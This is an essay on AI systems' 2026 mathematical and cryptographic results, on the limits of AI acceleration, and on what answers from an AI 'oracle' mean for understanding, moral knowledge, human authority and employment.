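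Some of the results answered questions that computer scientists had worked on since the 1990s or earlier. One showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Another reduced the number of steps for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer with the right classical oracle could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. The model proved that it can, though most experts had expected the opposite.

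The quality of the papers varied. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. About 42% had Lean proofs by October 9, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told the magazine that several papers in that field were too vague to count as proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt suggested treating the whole collection as something like "raw data".

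Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the steps before it, but it can't check that the formal statement means the same as the statement in the paper, so an expert has to compare the two. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, said some of OpenAI's Lean proofs appeared to cover only part of what the papers stated, or a weaker version of it. Still, Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

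### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 as a doctoral student. The conjecture concerns a problem that can be pictured as colouring towns on a map from a fixed set of k colours. Each road between two towns has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. The task is to colour the towns so that as many of these rules as possible are satisfied.

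If a colouring satisfies every road, it is easy to find. We guess a colour for one town, and the rules then determine the colour of every town we can reach from it. If this leads to a contradiction, we try another colour for the first town, and after at most k guesses we have the answer. The method fails when even the best colouring breaks a few rules, because following one of those rules gives the wrong colours to the towns beyond that road.

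Khot conjectured that there is no good way around this. Choose any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell apart

- maps on which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the roads, and
- maps on which no colouring satisfies more than a share δ.

For example, it would be NP-hard to distinguish a map that is 99% satisfiable from one that is at most 1% satisfiable. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a fast way to tell the two apart would exist only if P equals NP.

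The conjecture matters mainly for its consequences. The Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast algorithm that guarantees at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. It would also imply similar limits on approximate solutions to many other problems.

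Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, had worked on related questions for seven years. On September 11 a friend texted to ask whether he was close to settling the conjecture. Minzer thought it was a joke until more messages arrived with rumours that OpenAI had a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two doctoral students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, had already proved a related result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, but had not finished writing it up. In that conjecture the rules are looser, and a colour at one end of a road can allow up to four colours at the other.

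A mathematician and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper on September 14, with a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), one consequence of their result is that even if three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, finding such a colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is still NP-hard. OpenAI followed three weeks later with stronger results.

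Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, began reading OpenAI's paper that evening. Her husband published some of her text messages to him in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she wrote. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. She could not read it without help from AI.

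Proofs in this area usually turn each colour into a long table of bits. In a standard version, the table for colour i lists the i-th bit of every string of k bits. A test picks a random string, flips a few of its bits, and compares the table's entries for the two strings. A table that encodes a single colour usually passes, because the flips rarely change bit i. A table in which each entry depends slightly on many bits fails more often. To follow such a proof, a reader needs to know how often the right tables pass (completeness) and how often the wrong ones can pass (soundness).

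Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of either in the paper. She asked GPT-6 Astra, which put one together from claims scattered throughout the text. The proof used a new and "bizarre" code with a complicated recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers had tried. She noticed that OpenAI had proved the main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, without using the conjecture. She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code, and that people had a lot to learn "from the aliens".

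Because the proof had a Lean certificate, Moshkovitz could be confident that the Unique Games Conjecture was true well before she could explain why. Aaronson wrote on October 7 that almost none of the 372 results seemed to have been understood by anyone yet. Unique Games is therefore an unusually clear example of a machine giving people a correct answer without the understanding that normally comes with it.

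### From the Riemann hypothesis to four-dimensional spheres

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. About one in every ln(n) numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes below n, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

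On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. Alpöge had guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. Aaronson expected that mathematicians would need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

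Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP are different, which is the algebraic version of P versus NP. The result concerns two similar formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both multiply entries together, one from each row and column, in every possible way. The determinant adds some of the products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n table, any method for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication needs at least about

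n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

steps, for some constant c. The exponent grows with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both proofs come with Lean code, and both end with a diagonal argument, the method that Turing used in 1936. They leave a large gap, as Aaronson noted, because the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

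Other problems were solved in the same few weeks. AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson explained that the proof rules out a class of large quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to connect all the points of a network at the lowest cost. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had checked and simplified them. On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to two more problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts called them the two big open problems in optimization.

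The latest result came on December 4, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The main result has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

### Attacks on cryptography

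Most encryption today relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so cryptographers have been developing replacements. AI has found weaknesses in several of them.

HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, so halving it reduces the attacker's work to its square root. A Claude model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the following day, before anyone had put it into use.

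A more general attack became public in November. Several of the new standards depend on the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Designers chose lattices with extra structure to keep the keys short. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model discovered a quantum algorithm that solves these structured lattice problems in far less than exponential time.

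The algorithm does not immediately endanger anyone's messages, because it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and would be impractically slow even on one. Aaronson added that companies tend to combine the new schemes with older ones. But he expected cryptographers to return to unstructured lattices, which need longer keys and have not been broken so far. Nobody had proved that the structured problems were hard, and, as in earlier cases, people were too reassured by years of failed attempts to solve them.

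### What limits the returns to intelligence

After the October release, the physicist Frank (2026) argued in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that the release meant little for the rest of science. Mathematics, like chess, consists of applying formal rules, which Frank said computers were always going to be good at, whereas other sciences depend on experiments whose results can't be predicted by thinking alone. The claim about mathematics overlooks how hard proofs are to find. Computers could apply the rules of logic for decades without coming close to settling the Riemann hypothesis, because there are too many possible sequences of steps to try. The claim about other sciences is more convincing, but it leaves open how much experiments would slow down a very capable AI.

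Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had considered this in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker, and Amodei asked how much more we would achieve with extra intelligence. He listed five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and so do experiments on them.
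- **Missing data.** More intelligence does not help much when nobody has made the necessary measurements.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light.

Pure mathematics largely avoids the first four limits. A proof needs no laboratory, its premises contain all the data, and nobody has to give permission. This helps explain why the most dramatic results came from mathematics. Amodei also expected AI to get around many of the limits over time, for instance by designing better experiments, and predicted that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

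The best evidence on whether testing in the outside world can keep pace with AI comes from working scientists. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

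A backlog can grow even while research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight. If AI raises these numbers to twenty and ten, the laboratory tests 25% more, but its backlog grows five times as fast. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, which may be wrong.

How much the slow stages matter depends on their share of the work. If a share f of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the project as a whole becomes

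1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. If thinking takes half the time, even an infinitely fast thinker can only double the speed. To get Amodei's tenfold acceleration, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, including much of the experimental part.

### Forecasting events and lives

Questions about the future are a good test of an oracle, because the answers can't be in its training data. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

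In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best AI system, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Lower scores are better. AI had already overtaken the general public. If it kept improving at the same rate, it would catch up with the superforecasters in about November 2026, with an uncertainty range from the end of 2025 to early 2028.

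An AI that matched the superforecasters would still be far from able to answer every question about the future. A score of 0.081 is about what someone would get by giving a 72% chance to whatever actually happened. How low a score can go also depends on the events. If an event has a probability p given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecast has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a 30% chance. Nobody knows how far below 0.081 a better forecaster could get.

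Predictions about individual lives have been much less accurate. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each from a child's birth to age nine. The teams used machine learning to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes, and did barely better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family.

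These were 2020 methods, and today's systems might do better. But the poor results were partly due to missing information, which has little to do with method. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and found that important events had often happened after the data ended or had never been in the data.

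More data helps in predicting people's lives. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model, life2vec, on Danish health, income and work records covering about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, with about 78% accuracy when deaths and survivals were given equal weight. Guessing would score 50%. This is useful for estimating risks across a population, but it leaves a lot of doubt about any one person.

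### Paid projects and the "growing chasm"

Freelance work is harder to explain with Amodei's list. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The agents got the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

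In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the best agent still failed on most projects.

None of the five limits explains those failures. Freelancers had already completed every project with the same information, so the data existed and the work was physically possible. The AI systems failed because they lacked the ability, so the score should probably keep rising, while the accuracy of forecasts about individual lives might not.

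In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and how well it does on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

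There is a good reason why verifiable tasks would come first. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and Lean can pick out the one that worked. If nothing could tell a good attempt from a bad one, we would have to choose at random, and our chance would be back to 1 in 10,000. Developers can also use automatic checks in training, by rewarding a model each time its answer passes. Neither method works as well for a building design or a piece of music, because judging each attempt takes a person's time.

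The October release contains some evidence for the chasm. The Unique Games proof passed a strict automatic check in Lean, which tests a proof's logic but not the clarity of its writing. The explanation was so poor that an expert needed AI to read it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

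The Remote Labor Index partly supports Patel, because its scores have risen quickly even though people judge the work. But it doesn't directly contradict Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. AI could be improving quickly at open-ended work and even more quickly at mathematics, and there is no common scale for comparing progress on proofs with progress on building designs. The freelance projects also had clear instructions and a finished example for comparison. The index does not test more open-ended work, such as deciding which building a town needs or which research is worth doing. There is therefore strong evidence that AI is improving at both kinds of work, but much weaker evidence about whether the gap between them is growing or closing.

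### Why the record cannot show where progress stops

Forecasts based on the record have gone out of date quickly in 2026. On November 19, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether it would be several more years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof. Brown's remark that AI had solved no Millennium problems was true for only about five weeks.

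These successes don't show that AI systems will solve every problem at this rate. Published results are a biased sample, since companies have less reason to publicise the problems their systems failed to solve. OpenAI's agents worked on all of the open Millennium problems in September, and the company announced the one they solved. Their failure on the others is not strong evidence that they couldn't solve them, because staff moved the agents off those problems after a few days.

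The solved problems also came from lists that people had already made. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts this "checklist" idea of progress with the view that mathematics is open-ended. A count of solved problems can be strong evidence of how well AI does on the checklist, but it doesn't measure how many other questions there are.

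## Knowing the answer, understanding it and choosing the question

In Robert Sheckley's story *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953), a vanished race has left behind Answerer, a machine that knows everything and can answer any valid question. Lingman, an old biologist who has spent his life looking for the machine, asks it what life is. It replies that the question has no meaning, because what he calls life is only part of something larger. His partner Morran, a physicist, asks whether the universe is expanding and gets a similar reply. They keep trying for hours, until Lingman apparently dies. The story ends with the line "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer."

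Answerer never says anything false, but its visitors leave without what they came for. An asker may therefore want more than a correct answer.

### Repairing a bad question

Part of the trouble is bad design. Answerer thinks its builders should have let it try to untangle confused questions. Lingman shows how this could work when he imagines someone asking why they were born under Scorpio. He says he couldn't answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. That reply is already useful because it tells the asker which assumption to drop. Chatbots routinely point out mistaken assumptions like this, and they also ask users what they meant.

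To repair a question, a machine has to work out what the asker wants. Klowden and Tao (2026) give an example in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If an AI system assumes that zero is allowed, it can produce a formally verified proof that the theorem is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Anyone who knows the problem can see that zero is not meant to be allowed. The question "What is the best job for me?" is harder to repair if the asker has not decided how much free time is worth compared with pay. The machine can ask about this, but the asker then has to supply part of the question.

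Someone might ask the machine to choose the question as well as answer it. In 1997 the philosopher Ned Markosian published a puzzle in which an angel offers to answer one question for a group of philosophers. They ask for the best question they could ask and its answer. The angel replies that the best question is the one they have just asked, and that its answer is the one they are now hearing. If the angel is right, the best possible question got a worthless answer, which suggests that it wasn't the best question.

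A more helpful angel might have named a question about curing cancer. But it would have needed some standard for "best", and philosophers might have preferred a question about free will. A machine that repairs questions escapes Sheckley's problem, because the asker no longer needs to know most of the answer. The asker still needs to want something, though, because otherwise the machine can't distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

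### Being told and understanding

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and it says yes. The asker now knows that this is true but not why. A drawing shows why. We start with one dot, add three along two sides to make a two-by-two square, then five more to make a three-by-three square, and so on. Someone who has seen this can guess that cubes work similarly. Adding layers of 7, 19 and then 37 blocks to a single block makes cubes of 8, 27 and 64 blocks. The oracle's "yes" gives no hint of this. Understanding means grasping why something is true and being able to use the reasons, as the person who saw the drawing can.

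William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that mathematicians mainly want understanding. His *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) describes people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list. It also discusses the proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on an enormous computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts that it was correct. People wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and they couldn't learn that from the calculation.

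In 2010 a student asked on a mathematics website what was left for an ordinary person to contribute when so many brilliant people were already at work. *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (2011), a post on the American Mathematical Society's blog, reprints Thurston's reply: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston added that famous results such as Fermat's last theorem matter mainly because trying to prove them led mathematicians to new ideas.

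Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that mathematicians would find an oracle "unsatisfactory" if it only told them whether theorems are true or false. If a proof doesn't explain its result, they look for another one that does, and they get almost as much credit for a new proof of an old theorem as for a new theorem.

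Yet mathematicians give most of their prizes and best jobs to people who prove theorems first. David Bessis, a former mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that this is because understanding is hard to measure, whereas a proof is either right or wrong. Proving a hard theorem almost always took new concepts, so theorems could serve as a proxy for understanding. Bessis's own reputation rests on solving a well-known conjecture, but he calls the David who solved it a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions that made the solution possible. He thinks finding those definitions was his real achievement.

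Theorems lose their value as a sign of understanding once a machine can produce one that nobody understands. Bessis imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. The proof that Alpöge announced in November was more than eight times as long. Klowden and Tao call proofs "odorless" if they pass every check but give little sense of why they work, which steps are new or where else the method might apply.

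There are reasons to be cautious about Thurston's view. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted his essay, answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* compares his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians and finds that they disagree about what proofs are for. Sussman's *Only Anatevka* (2026) accuses the profession of blaming AI companies for its own habits. A petition had complained that mathematicians may be "forced" to abandon a project when AI reaches the result first, even if their approach would have added insight, and Sussman asks who is forcing them.

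Sussman's point is good, but it is about how mathematicians reward each other. They could still be right that understanding deserves more credit than they have given it.

How much it matters to understand an answer also depends on what the answer is for. A patient usually just wants the correct dose. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the solution for a century or two. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. People who ask out of curiosity often want more than a true answer.

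### AI as a teacher

An oracle that answers "yes" can also be asked why. When Riehl described her unsatisfactory oracle, Daniel Litt asked why an AI system that can prove an impressive theorem shouldn't also be able to explain it very well. He had learned an unfamiliar area of geometry by asking ChatGPT questions that would have annoyed a human expert. Riehl partly agreed, saying that the job isn't finished when an AI system produces a long, obscure proof.

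The philosopher Alison Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission, in which a pupil takes the teacher's word for something, from propagation, in which the pupil comes to know it first-hand. An oracle transmits knowledge if it only says "yes", and propagates it if it draws the squares of dots and lets the pupil work out the cubes. Nothing suggests that only people can propagate knowledge, and AI has already helped an expert follow the badly written Unique Games proof.

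It is less clear how far a good teacher could take us. The programmer Fernando Borretti wrote *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* the day after OpenAI announced its ten results in August. He predicts that AI will teach better than people do, but that its mathematics will eventually be too advanced for anyone to reach in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialise. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful in *Math after AI*. He points out that universities teach undergraduates quantum mechanics, which took some of history's best scientists generations to develop. Undergraduates can learn it because people invented abstractions that compress the earlier work, and Barak expects AI to compress its findings for us in the same way.

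A theorem about proofs limits what Barak can hope for. If the standard axioms are consistent, then for any computable limit on the length of a proof, such as a million times the square of the length of the statement, some statements have proofs but none within that limit. Otherwise a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by checking every proof up to the limit, and that problem is undecidable. So even a perfect teacher would have no short proof to show for some theorems. But nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about are like this, and people can often follow the main idea of a proof without checking every step.

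Pupils have to understand things for themselves, even with the best teacher. Thurston called transferring understanding "hard and tricky", and noted that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little out of it. Klowden and Tao see many students handing their coursework to AI almost immediately, which gets them the answers without learning the skills. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that people can understand more mathematics even if AI produces most of it, but that human understanding might stall unless universities change.

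An AI that answers everything would still leave people plenty to understand. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand, and that we shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. It is a separate question whether understanding something a machine already understands can give a life meaning.

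### What an oracle could say about how to live

It isn't obvious what a correct answer to a moral or practical question would be. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether it is wrong to eat meat. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the oracle can report the answer as it would report the boiling point of iron. But the asker would have trouble checking it, because ethics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. People would have to compare the answer with their own moral judgement, which might itself be wrong. If there are no moral facts, the oracle would report that, and the asker would still have to decide whether to eat meat.

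On another view, the right answer depends on the asker's own attitudes, and might be whatever they would want after learning all the relevant facts and thinking clearly about them. The oracle could know this better than the asker does, and it could correctly tell one person to move to the countryside and another to stay in the city. But "thinking clearly" can mean different things. A person might want one life after a year in a monastery and another after a year in business, and both years would teach them something relevant. The oracle could report what the person would want in each case. To turn this into advice, someone must decide which of these imagined selves should count.

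A person's choice may also help determine which answer is right. The philosopher Ruth Chang considers choices where neither option seems better, such as between a career in law and one in philosophy. If the two careers were exactly equally good, adding $500 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. It doesn't seem to, so they are not exactly equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". She argues that a person can commit to one of them and thereby create a new reason for it.

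Other philosophers reply that one career may be better even if we can't tell which. If they are right, an oracle could name the better career. If Chang is right, the correct answer before the choice is that neither is better. The oracle might still predict which career the person will choose, but that prediction wouldn't give them a reason to choose it.

Predicting how people will feel afterwards may not settle the matter either. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change what we care about. A woman may come to value family life above everything if she has a child, but come to value her independence if she doesn't. An oracle could correctly tell her that she'll be glad either way, but that wouldn't help her decide.

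### Deferring to a moral expert

Suppose there are moral facts and the oracle reports them. Hills argued in 2009 that we would still have a strong reason not to simply take its word. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she can't explain why, or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather shoes. Hills thinks moral understanding consists of the ability to do such things. We need it to judge new cases, to justify ourselves to other people and to do the right thing for the right reasons. If a hospital turned off a patient's life support on the oracle's recommendation, it would owe the family a better explanation than the recommendation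 itself.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys other possible explanations of what is wrong with trusting someone's word on moral matters, including that it damages our character. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong with such trust but argues that all the main explanations fail, including the one based on understanding.

Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that relying on other people for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for any other kind. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that being told something gives us knowledge at best, but denies that we would understand more by ignoring a reliable source. Like a student who looks up the answer at the back of the book, Eleanor could still work out why the answer is right, and might find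 this easier once she knows where the argument has to end.

This reply seems right to me as far as a single answer goes.

Someone who has to act within the hour should follow reliable advice and think about the reasons later. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people who refuse all second-hand moral reasons, and trust themselves too much, become hard to deliberate with. Hills's argument is stronger against a lifelong habit of relying on advice. If Eleanor asked the oracle about every moral question and never asked why, she might always do the right thing and still be unable to explain why it was right.

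Asking why would help her. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give us moral understanding when it is cooperative and we don't merely defer to it. But explanation may have limits. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, someone who has never been betrayed might follow every step of an oracle's explanation of why betrayal is wrong and still miss something.

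### Who decides what matters

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", so he thinks people can't lose that job to AI. He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value that people assign to them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians are entitled to value them differently. He compares this to the invention of alchemy, after which nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards because the price of gold had collapsed.

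Many people say that AI isn't good at finding interesting problems, a weaker claim than Braverman's but easy to confuse with it. Riehl said in March that she had seen no examples of AI coming up with problem statements or new mathematical worlds to explore. This is a claim about ability, and it may stop being true. Barak warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Bessis, who puts concepts at the centre of mathematics, expects machines to eventually surpass people at creating them.

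Borretti goes further and predicts that AI will have better taste than people. At some point, he writes, a person who chooses research directions for an AI system will get worse results than one who gives it a proof checker and lets it work. He also thinks companies that keep people involved so that humans understand the results will lose to companies that don't.

Calling results "worse" requires some way of measuring them. If the aim is to design better drugs, AI could well become better than people at choosing which mathematics to develop. If the aim is to find theorems that mathematicians will enjoy, AI might predict their reactions better than they could themselves. In both cases the machine would be better at working out how to achieve an aim that somebody else has set.

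An election shows the difference between accuracy and authority. A perfect opinion poll would predict every vote, but it wouldn't elect anybody. If officials cancelled the election and appointed the winner of the poll, the same person would take office, but voters would have lost the power to change their minds on the day. Similarly, an AI system could identify exactly what we value without having any right to decide it for us. But having authority doesn't make people wise. Voters can choose badly, and mathematicians can neglect a subject they would have loved.

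Braverman's claim is about authority, so it could still hold even if all of Borretti's predictions came true. Klowden and Tao's comparison with astronomy supports Braverman. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, but people still reasonably care more about the Earth than about other planets. Similarly, they could accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still care most about human concerns.

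The claim is less secure if importance is partly a matter of fact. Bessis notes that when Descartes connected algebra with geometry, people at the time saw clearly that something major had happened. The connection let mathematicians solve old problems in one field with methods from the other, which would have been true even if nobody had admired it. An AI system could discover facts like this and correct people who had overlooked them. It still couldn't tell them how much to care about solving those problems, unless there are also facts about what people ought to care about.

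People can also keep their authority in name but lose it in practice. They might delegate their decisions, as people with authority usually can. An AI system that chooses which results people see could change what they care about without anyone agreeing to it. Competition could have a similar effect if Borretti is right about companies. Yet Borretti ends by saying people can choose whether to make themselves obsolete, which assumes they still have the authority Braverman wants them to use.

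Using that authority well takes some understanding of the options. Braverman thinks mathematicians can be a credible reference point only if plenty of them are still doing mathematics. A committee that had to choose between a hundred AI-generated research programmes, and understood none of them, could still reject any of them, but it would have little idea which to reject and would probably end up asking the AI.

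## Whether people would still contribute when machines do everything better

People could still do some jobs even if machines did every job better, because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does it better.

### Why a worse teacher should still teach

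Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 designs or give 100 lessons, while a person can make 1 design or give 10 lessons. The machine is better at both. But the machine gives up one design for every lesson, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in teaching.

Suppose a town wants 100 lessons and as many designs as possible, and has ten hours of machine time. If the machine works alone, it teaches for one hour and makes 900 designs in the other nine. A person who spends an hour designing raises the total to 901. If the person spends that hour giving ten lessons instead, the machine has six more minutes for designing, and the total is 910.

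This depends on machine hours being scarce. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026) that people could keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would do this, but a shortage of energy might not, because people need energy too.

The price of a machine hour determines what the person's work is worth. At $500 an hour, the machine's lessons cost $5 each, so the person's ten lessons are worth $50. At $0.10 an hour, a lesson costs a tenth of a cent, so the person's ten lessons are worth one cent. Teaching is still the best use of the person's time, by the same factor of ten as before, but it is worth far less. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, no economic law guarantees enough jobs, or pay above some minimum.

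How bad this is depends on what a cent can buy. If machines make everything, the person can still exchange ten lessons for ten designs, nine more than they could make alone in an hour. The problem is goods that need something scarce besides machine time. If the land and energy for a loaf of bread cost $2, the person has to teach for 200 hours to buy it.

Smith thinks something similar happened to horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land for their stables and the time people spent caring for them became more valuable for other purposes. He thinks governments would probably prevent AI from pricing people out of energy in the same way.

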